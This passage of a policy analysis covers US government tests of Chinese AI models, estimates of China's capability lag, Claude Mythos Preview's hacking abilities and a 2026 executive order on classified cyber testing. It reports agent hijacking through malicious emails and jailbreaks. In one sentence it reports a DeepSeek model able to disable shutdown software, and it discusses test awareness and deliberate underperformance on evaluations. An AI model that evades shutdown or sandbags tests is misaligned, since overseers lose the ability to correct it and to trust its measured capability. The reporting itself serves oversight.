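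The result also depends heavily on the questions. A few weeks later, CAISI used a larger set of questions to test another Chinese model. On that set, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese. NIST warned readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones.

Independent researchers have found the same tendency. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1 and tested them on V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek had used in training R1. V3 censored about 13% of its answers, a much lower rate than R1's. The researchers reached V3 through Microsoft's cloud service, so the censorship does not come only from filters on DeepSeek's website.

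DeepSeek's political controls also seem to have tightened over time. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai indicating that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version the company had released up to June 2025. CAISI found that the same model was DeepSeek's most secure, so the company was tightening political controls and improving resistance to attack at the same time.

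CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a later experiment in which DeepSeek switched to party messaging in about a quarter of its answers on politically sensitive topics, even when the question was about a country other than China.

The Chinese government says publicly that AI output should uphold the country's core socialist values, Pakistan Today notes, so it would not regard all of this as a fault. CAISI has solid evidence of what the models do here, but Americans and Chinese officials disagree about whether it is a weakness.

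### Adoption

Finally, the evaluation measured how widely people used DeepSeek's models. Downloads from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks. According to Ticong, that was about 25% more than the American open-weight model had received in its first month.

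These numbers are rough guides at best. The percentage is large partly because DeepSeek was little known before R1. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a whole company, and outsiders cannot count the queries sent to a model on a private server.

NIST's announcement nevertheless listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek "lagged". That is true on some measures. Figures in CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, though R1 was ahead on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's rapid growth was the finding least flattering to the United States, but CAISI published it, with a warning that wider use of the models might endanger developers, consumers and national security.

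### The critics

Hartford, a developer of open models, made the most detailed attack in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling the evaluation "a political hit piece". Hartford has a stake as the maker of "uncensored" models that refuse very little, but several of the objections deserve an answer.

One criticism is that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends user data to servers in China, and running its weights, which doesn't send data anywhere. Hartford pointed out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. This matters because the Action Plan had asked CAISI to consider backdoors, and a reader who saw only Lutnick's warning that foreign AI is "dangerous" might well assume the testers had found some.

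Even if a company runs the model on its own server, an agent can still read a malicious email and follow the instructions in it. The hijacking test measured this weakness.

Hartford also complained that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's, and so had blamed DeepSeek for a weakness that open models share. But gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, resisted the jailbreak much better, so openness alone does not explain DeepSeek's 94%. Still, gpt-oss is only one model, and it comes from one of the richest companies in the field. If CAISI had included Llama and Mistral's models, readers could have seen whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or gpt-oss unusually strong.

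The complaint about private benchmarks is harder to settle. Hartford called them unscientific because nobody else can reproduce the results. CAISI had the usual reason to withhold the questions, but doing so means outsiders have to trust the testers. In this evaluation, outsiders could at least check the public benchmarks, which include the tests with the widest gaps in the table above.

Hartford was right that CAISI counted how often American models repeated Chinese government narratives but did not measure how often any model repeated misleading American ones. The finding therefore supports a warning about Chinese political influence but does not show that the American models are neutral.

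Most of the political framing came from Lutnick and the announcement. The technical findings are more measured, though the choice of headline comparisons favours the American side. DeepSeek is compared with GPT-5 and Opus 4 on ability and resistance to hijacking, but with GPT-5-mini on cost. The Pentagon chose its material in a similar way for *Soviet Military Power* in the 1980s. Readers of that series could not check its claims about Soviet lasers, for example, whereas a sceptic in 2025 could download V3.1 and repeat many of the tests.

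The report gave support to members of Congress who wanted to restrict DeepSeek. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that it might win more votes from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act.

DeepSeek later commissioned an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), on terms that gave it no power to revise or veto the findings. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. It is unclear whether CAISI's report influenced these changes. If it did, the United States helped make a rival's product safer, including for Americans who use it, by publishing its weaknesses.

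### Why the government published this comparison

Officials gave some of their reasons publicly. NIST presented the evaluation as a response to the Action Plan, which had told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish where appropriate. The State Department official quoted in July wanted to raise awareness, but was talking about the tests for political bias, not hacking or cost.

Lutnick, at least, also made clear that he wanted to steer buyers, using the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That aim fits the Action Plan's premise that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards. A secret report could not have steered buyers, because the people who choose between models are mostly programmers and companies without security clearances.

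It is reasonable to infer that the government published because secrecy would have been pointless, although no official said so. DeepSeek and the Chinese government could run most of the same tests. An intelligence agency might have preferred to keep secret that Chinese AI agents were easy to hijack, but security companies had been publishing similar findings since January, and CAISI's attacks relied on known techniques.

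It is also an inference that the government published the evaluation because the United States came out ahead. Lutnick's triumphant tone and the discretion the Action Plan allowed both support it. Against it, CAISI included the growth in DeepSeek's use and later reported that V4 was often cheaper. But CAISI still found American models more capable in both reports, so they are weak evidence of what officials would do with worse news. A stronger test would be whether officials published a CAISI finding that a Chinese model had overtaken the best American model in hacking.

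The evaluation did little, if anything, to change buyers' behaviour. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were using Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. The models' low cost, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance were still attracting users, and the committee concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. Part of the committee's evidence is in a classified annex, which the companies it hopes to persuade cannot read.

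## November 2025 to May 2026: Measuring China's distance from the frontier in months

CAISI wrote its September 2025 report on DeepSeek largely for people choosing a model, so it compared price, security, censorship and popularity as well as ability. Over the next seven months, its reports turned to the broader question of how China's AI industry compared with America's. By May 2026, the centre was publishing the gap in months.

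### From products to countries

The change began with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published a short evaluation in December. According to NIST, the model was the most capable from China when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In hacking and software engineering, it still trailed GPT-5, released three months earlier, and Opus 4, released nearly six months earlier. In one mathematics contest, however, it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%.

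Some of the evaluation still concerned the product. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. CAISI also concluded that the release showed "growing depth" in China's AI sector, because more Chinese companies were now building models close to the best. It did not yet quantify China's position.

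On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by about eight months. This is a capability lag, the time by which one country's best released model trails another's. The evaluation's main chart plotted the best released American and Chinese models over time.

CAISI still compared prices, and found that depending on the benchmark, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. But the report had no section on security or censorship, and CAISI did not explain why. Businesses that had read in 2025 how easily outsiders could hijack DeepSeek's agents could not tell from the report whether V4 was safer.

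The omission was probably not a lasting policy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published that July, included security tests again, but not censorship tests. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten exercises that involved writing working exploits.

### The nine benchmarks

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved, and the last row contains the overall scores CAISI calculated from the results.

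| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
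| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of the benchmarks were held out. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, CAISI used a version that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, although a few third parties may have seen it. The cyber test has 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University, and CAISI estimated V4's score from only some of them.

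V4 came within five points of Opus 4.6 on six benchmarks and beat it on four of them. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Whether V4 was close to Opus 4.6 therefore depends on how you combine the nine results.

### Ability and difficulty

CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for estimating students' ability and exam questions' difficulty at the same time. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Unlike this method, a simple average would treat a point gained on an easy test the same as a point gained on a hard one.

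Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

1 / [1 + exp(δ − θ)].

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. As ability rises above difficulty, the chance approaches 100% but never reaches it. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to find the abilities and difficulties that best matched the successes and failures. It weighted the five fields equally, as well as the benchmarks within each field.

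On CAISI's published scale, a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's (3 to the power of 460/200). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The same gap matters less on very easy tasks:

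| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance of solving it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The two models score almost the same on the mathematics contests. Both solve nearly all the problems, so even a large difference in ability changes the score by only a few points.

CAISI gives a margin of error of ±28 points for each model. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is about 40 points, and GPT-5.5's odds are between 10 and 16 times V4's. These margins leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tests, which is probably larger.

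The formula also assumes that a model with more ability is better at everything. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks even though its overall score was 199 points lower. Some of that is chance, since OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems and a five-point lead amounts to one or two answers. The gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. ARC-AGI-2 was V4's only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics contests together. A government that cared more about science than puzzles could reasonably have chosen different weights and found a smaller gap.

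### From points to months

Analysts convert a Chinese model's score into a lag by measuring how long before its release American models had reached the same level. V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a straight line to the results of each country's successive top-scoring models, and the American line was also about eight months ahead.

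The fitted lines are useful because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models seldom have the same score. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the lag. An analyst can match the Chinese model with the American model that scores just above it, which understates the lag, or with the one just below it, which overstates the lag. scaling01 prefers the third method, comparing fitted lines.

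Data from the research organisation Epoch AI show how much the choice matters. Epoch combines many benchmarks into its own index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on it. GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, scored slightly lower at 150, while Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored slightly higher at 153.5.

An analyst could also divide the gap in points by the pace of progress. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2, 6.6 points higher. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 6.6-point gap equals nearly six months of progress.

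For V4, dividing the point gap by DeepSeek's pace of improvement gives a longer lag than CAISI's eight months. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes by tomwong001, puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 points in January 2025 and V4 at about 800. At that pace, roughly 43 points a month, gaining 460 points would take nearly 11 months. CAISI's figure is the time since American models were about where V4 is now, not a forecast of when a Chinese model will match GPT-5.5.

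The same gap in ability also equals fewer months when progress is faster. Models that did not reason at length before answering improved by 6 points a year on Epoch's index. At that pace, a gap of 8 points equals 16 months, but at 14 points a year it equals about seven. If progress sped up again, China's lag in months could shrink even as the gap in ability grew.

An eight-month lag can occur whether the gap is growing, shrinking or staying the same. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took the V4 report as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. However, CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which suggests a fairly steady gap. tomwong001 also read the two countries' lines as rising at about the same rate.

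### Why DeepSeek reached a different answer

DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 much closer to the frontier, about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The main cause was the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report. CAISI added others, and V4 did worst on three of those: the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and so did not pick them to make V4 look weak. It also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it unlikely that CAISI had set up the model badly.

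V4 may have done better on public benchmarks because its training data included the questions or similar material, which could explain its low scores on the two held-out tests. Alternatively, V4 may actually be weaker at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The results cannot separate these explanations, and outsiders cannot check PortBench.

The same disagreement arose over GLM-5.2. Its maker, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming tasks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai and DeepSeek both have a commercial reason to favour flattering benchmarks. CAISI could be biased in the other direction, though its advance commitment offers some protection.

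The difference between two months and eight also matters for safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader that knows it is further ahead can take more precautions without losing. American developers who believed DeepSeek's figures would therefore have had more reason to skimp on precautions than those who believed CAISI's. Publishing a more accurate estimate could reduce that pressure if the lead is real.

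### Other estimates of the gap

Researchers and companies have also made many estimates. Epoch AI compared the United States and China on its index and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a figure from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence and Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) discussed the future effects of American restrictions.

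| Estimate | Date | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| CNAS | Translated September 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | About 3% |
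| Zhang Yaqin | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Could reach 9 months |

The percentages are hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, but Stanford's April figure was already 2.7%, so the two were measuring different things. A percentage also depends on where the scale starts. V4's overall score is 37% below GPT-5.5's on CAISI's scale. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the odds of success would not change, but the gap would shrink to 20%.

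The estimates in months are easier to compare, and most fall between three and 12. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the lag at "several months or more". In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated six to 12 months for the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This was longer than the four months that CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 later implied. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, and Zhang has spent years building up Chinese AI research, so neither is a neutral judge.

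China's apparent gain between CAISI's May and July reports may come partly from a change in the tests. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of its July calculation and added a test of writing exploits. On the eight benchmarks in both reports, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other, except on the hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 led by seven. Yet CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December. A government tracking a rival's lag over time has to recalculate the old scores whenever it changes the tests, or it may mistake the effect of the new tests for the rival's progress.

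Analysts also disagreed over Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute took it as proof that the usual lag of six to eight months had vanished, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* noted that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

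By late 2026 the most recent estimates differed, but both could be right because they describe different times. Zhang, an expert, judged the current gap to be two to three months. Ahmed warned of a future gap of nine months, as tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could slow Chinese developers down.

American intelligence agencies may have their own estimates of China's lag, which they would normally classify. The House Homeland Security Committee did not give a lag in months in the headline findings of its November 2026 report, but it warned that Chinese models might differ from American ones in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss.

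### What test scores cannot show about a country

CAISI's chart covers only models that companies have released, so a lag based on release dates depends on how long each country's companies hold their models back. If American developers spent three extra months testing every new model while Chinese developers released theirs immediately, the measured lag would shrink by three months even if what each side could build hadn't changed.

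Some observers thought in July 2026 that unreleased American systems would soon restore part of the lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) named GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which were then in development. The Chinese government or a Chinese company could also have a stronger unreleased model.

Leaving out even one model can change the estimated gap. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant deliberately excluded Anthropic's Claude Mythos and estimated a gap of less than two months, because Kimi K2.6 had slightly outscored the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on a private firm's index. In CAISI's July exploit-writing test, Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Another participant found Opus much better than Kimi in practical use, despite their similar scores.

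Results also depend on how testers prompt and equip a model. CAISI gave all the models the same agent software and computing budget, which is fair, but the software may suit some models better than others. Using Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5% to 10%. For example, a fall from 96% to 90% cuts the odds of success from 24:1 to 9:1, which would lower a model's score by nearly 180 points on CAISI's scale if all the problems were equally hard.

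CAISI limited each attempt at the hacking puzzles and PortBench to one million weighted tokens. Text that a model writes counts in full towards this limit, and text that it reads counts for much less. A low cap makes testing affordable but gives little information about long operations. In later UK AISI tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in used far more tokens, although the two counts are only roughly comparable. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their test results are a weaker guide to their behaviour in real use.

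Ordinary users may face a different gap from the one CAISI measures. In its July capability tests, the centre used versions of the leading American models without the companies' usual filters. Customers cannot normally get these versions, so for a criminal who wants help with hacking, the best available Chinese model may be closer to the best available American one than the measured lag suggests.

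The scores also don't measure China's computing capacity. CAISI ran V4 on rented H200 and B200 chips from the American company Nvidia, so its results don't show how many copies China could run on its own hardware. Moonshot depends on computers abroad for some of its work, a weakness that would not show up in Kimi's test scores. If it lost all access to them, it would expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

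It is also unclear how much of a Chinese model's ability China could reproduce alone. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models for distillation, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

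For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, proposed asking how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separated the capability China develops with its own chips, talent and data from the capability it gets through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources. A lag of eight months is consistent with relying mostly on either. A slowdown in America would also slow Chinese developers if they rely mostly on distillation, but they could use the time to catch up if they rely mostly on their own resources.

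Finally, a country can have strong models without using them militarily. The CNAS report, in Huxiu's translation, found that China's leading models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely. Chan added that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence than about spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and government. A country with that aim could gain much from models that are eight months old.

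## April to June 2026: The United States classifies its test of cyber ability

CAISI published its estimate of China's lag on 1 May 2026. Ten days later, The Washington Post reported that American officials were fighting over which agency should test frontier models. An American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had caused the dispute. By early June President Trump had ordered a classified test of cyber ability, and officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews.

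### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. In an experiment with Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight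 and found a finished exploit in the morning.

The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without help. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. A government therefore cannot tell from a company's plans whether the next model will be a powerful hacking tool, and has to test it.

The public saw little of the evidence because software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, and details of the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it does not reveal the text. Once a document is public, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the document has not changed since the hash was published. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

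Britain published an independent check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to take over the simulated network "The Last Ones". It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. AISI warned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

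Some critics thought the alarm was excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber benchmarks. Later British tests partly support them. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April, so Anthropic was not alone in having the ability for long. But the ability was real, and it had grown. UK AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

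American officials took it seriously at once. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, according to Horizon's guide *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* By May the NSA was testing the model, several people told Defense One for its article *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

### The agreements of 5 May

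On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that the government had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. One of their stated purposes is to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition".

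That phrase is an unusually plain official statement that tests of American models also provide information about national strength. Access to unreleased models fills one gap in CAISI's published comparison with China, but only for American models.

CAISI also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. It had published reports on only a few models, and most of what it knew about American models was unpublished even before it was told to stop publishing. Some later accounts wrongly described the 40 evaluations as published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for instance, credited the centre with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations".

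The announcement soon disappeared. Rozen (2026) reported on 11 May in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link led first to an error message and then to CAISI's website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). The removal concealed very little because the press had already reported the agreements.

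### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

By then the administration's Commerce officials and national security aides disagreed over who should evaluate models. One person called the dispute a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on computer security, wanted a large evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that this would discourage companies from cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Another group of aides opposed almost any regulation because it might slow American companies.

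Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, but he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too. Uren likewise thought the intelligence agencies should help assess models without controlling the whole process, partly because the NSA lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons.

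Himes has a strong argument for giving the NSA early access to models, because an agency that defends military networks needs to know what attackers may soon be able to do. But the NSA could have that access without deciding which models the government reviews or what the public learns about them.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying it might weaken America's lead in AI. The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web. It would also have given the government 90 days with new models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who still had influence, reportedly led the opposition. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, and that Sacks called the change a "game changer".

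### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The testing process is in section 3 of the order, whose text the Federal Register published on 5 June. It works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They have 60 days, until 1 August, and must consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.
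2. They determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
3. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".
4. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
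5. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together.
6. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance approval for a new model.

The order does not make clear what the NSA's director decides. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, but Horizon takes it to mean that the director decides whether each model is covered. The difference could matter if a company accepted the threshold but denied that its model had reached it. The order contains no procedure for settling such a dispute.

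The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not set a time between that release and the public one, or specify what happens if the government is still testing when the 30 days end. A developer could apparently go ahead but might then face other kinds of pressure, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out.

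A company can decline to hand over its model, but it cannot decline the label. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to this because the label depends on a benchmark the company "can't see or contest". Under the order itself, the label would have little practical effect on a company that stayed out of the programme, but it could still affect customers' trust and the company's relations with the government.

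The process covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Biden's 2024 memorandum, which Trump rescinded three days after signing the new order, had also covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The process also concerns models that a company plans to release. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, warned in its *Noteworthy* (2026) that this might encourage companies to keep more models for internal use. A government that wanted to know the country's full strength would need to test those models too.

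Trump gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, no task except consulting on the benchmark. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a joint leader, given its experience. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations.

The order also covers warnings to defenders. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to check reported software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model, which helps only if the recipients can act on the warning. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS doubted that rural hospitals and local utilities could, because many had barely adopted the security practices of a decade earlier. CISA, which was supposed to help them, had lost about a third of its staff since 2025.

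Trump was somewhat more open about testing the government's own AI systems. In the White House memorandum of 5 June, he gave the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to propose standard test methods for national security uses, "at appropriate classification levels". Officials would then review the methods and publish them "where appropriate". These tests check whether a system is fit for use, so they reveal less about how the country compares with its rivals.

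### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Cairncross was reportedly one of these officials. CAISI would continue to evaluate models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

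In the reply the Journal printed, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the report. Spokeswoman Liz Huston described Trump's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Without the text of the instruction, outsiders could not tell whether it covered Chinese models as well as American ones, or when it would end.

The reported halt left test results unpublished but did not classify them, and Trump's order for a classified benchmark contains no instruction to CAISI to stop publishing. Some of the evidence is still consistent with a decision to treat test results as state secrets. The halt came a week after the order, and the Journal linked it to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

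Rivalry between offices is at least as good an explanation, because an office that wants to take over a rival's work has a reason to silence that rival even if its results are harmless. A few weeks earlier, Cairncross had proposed an evaluation centre that would have competed with CAISI. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House had also removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

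The winners of this contest also disagreed with one another. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Because responsibility was so unsettled, officials may have wanted to avoid publishing a CAISI finding that the new classified process might contradict.

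CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause was short, at least for foreign models. This is evidence against a general policy of secrecy, but it is consistent with a narrower policy of keeping results about American models secret while allowing unfavourable comparisons of Chinese ones.

### Should the benchmark be secret?

Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but acknowledges that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Classification also lets testers include attack techniques and details of real networks that could never go in a public test.

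Another reason for secrecy is that a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them on purpose. If it also knew the threshold, it could try to stay just below it to avoid review.

The order weakens this protection, however, by letting developers ask whether a model is covered. If a company submits three increasingly capable versions and the answers are no, no and yes, it knows that the threshold lies between the second and third, without having seen any test questions. The agencies may also share their assessments with the company. A cooperative developer might therefore learn a good deal about the threshold while independent researchers and the public learn nothing.

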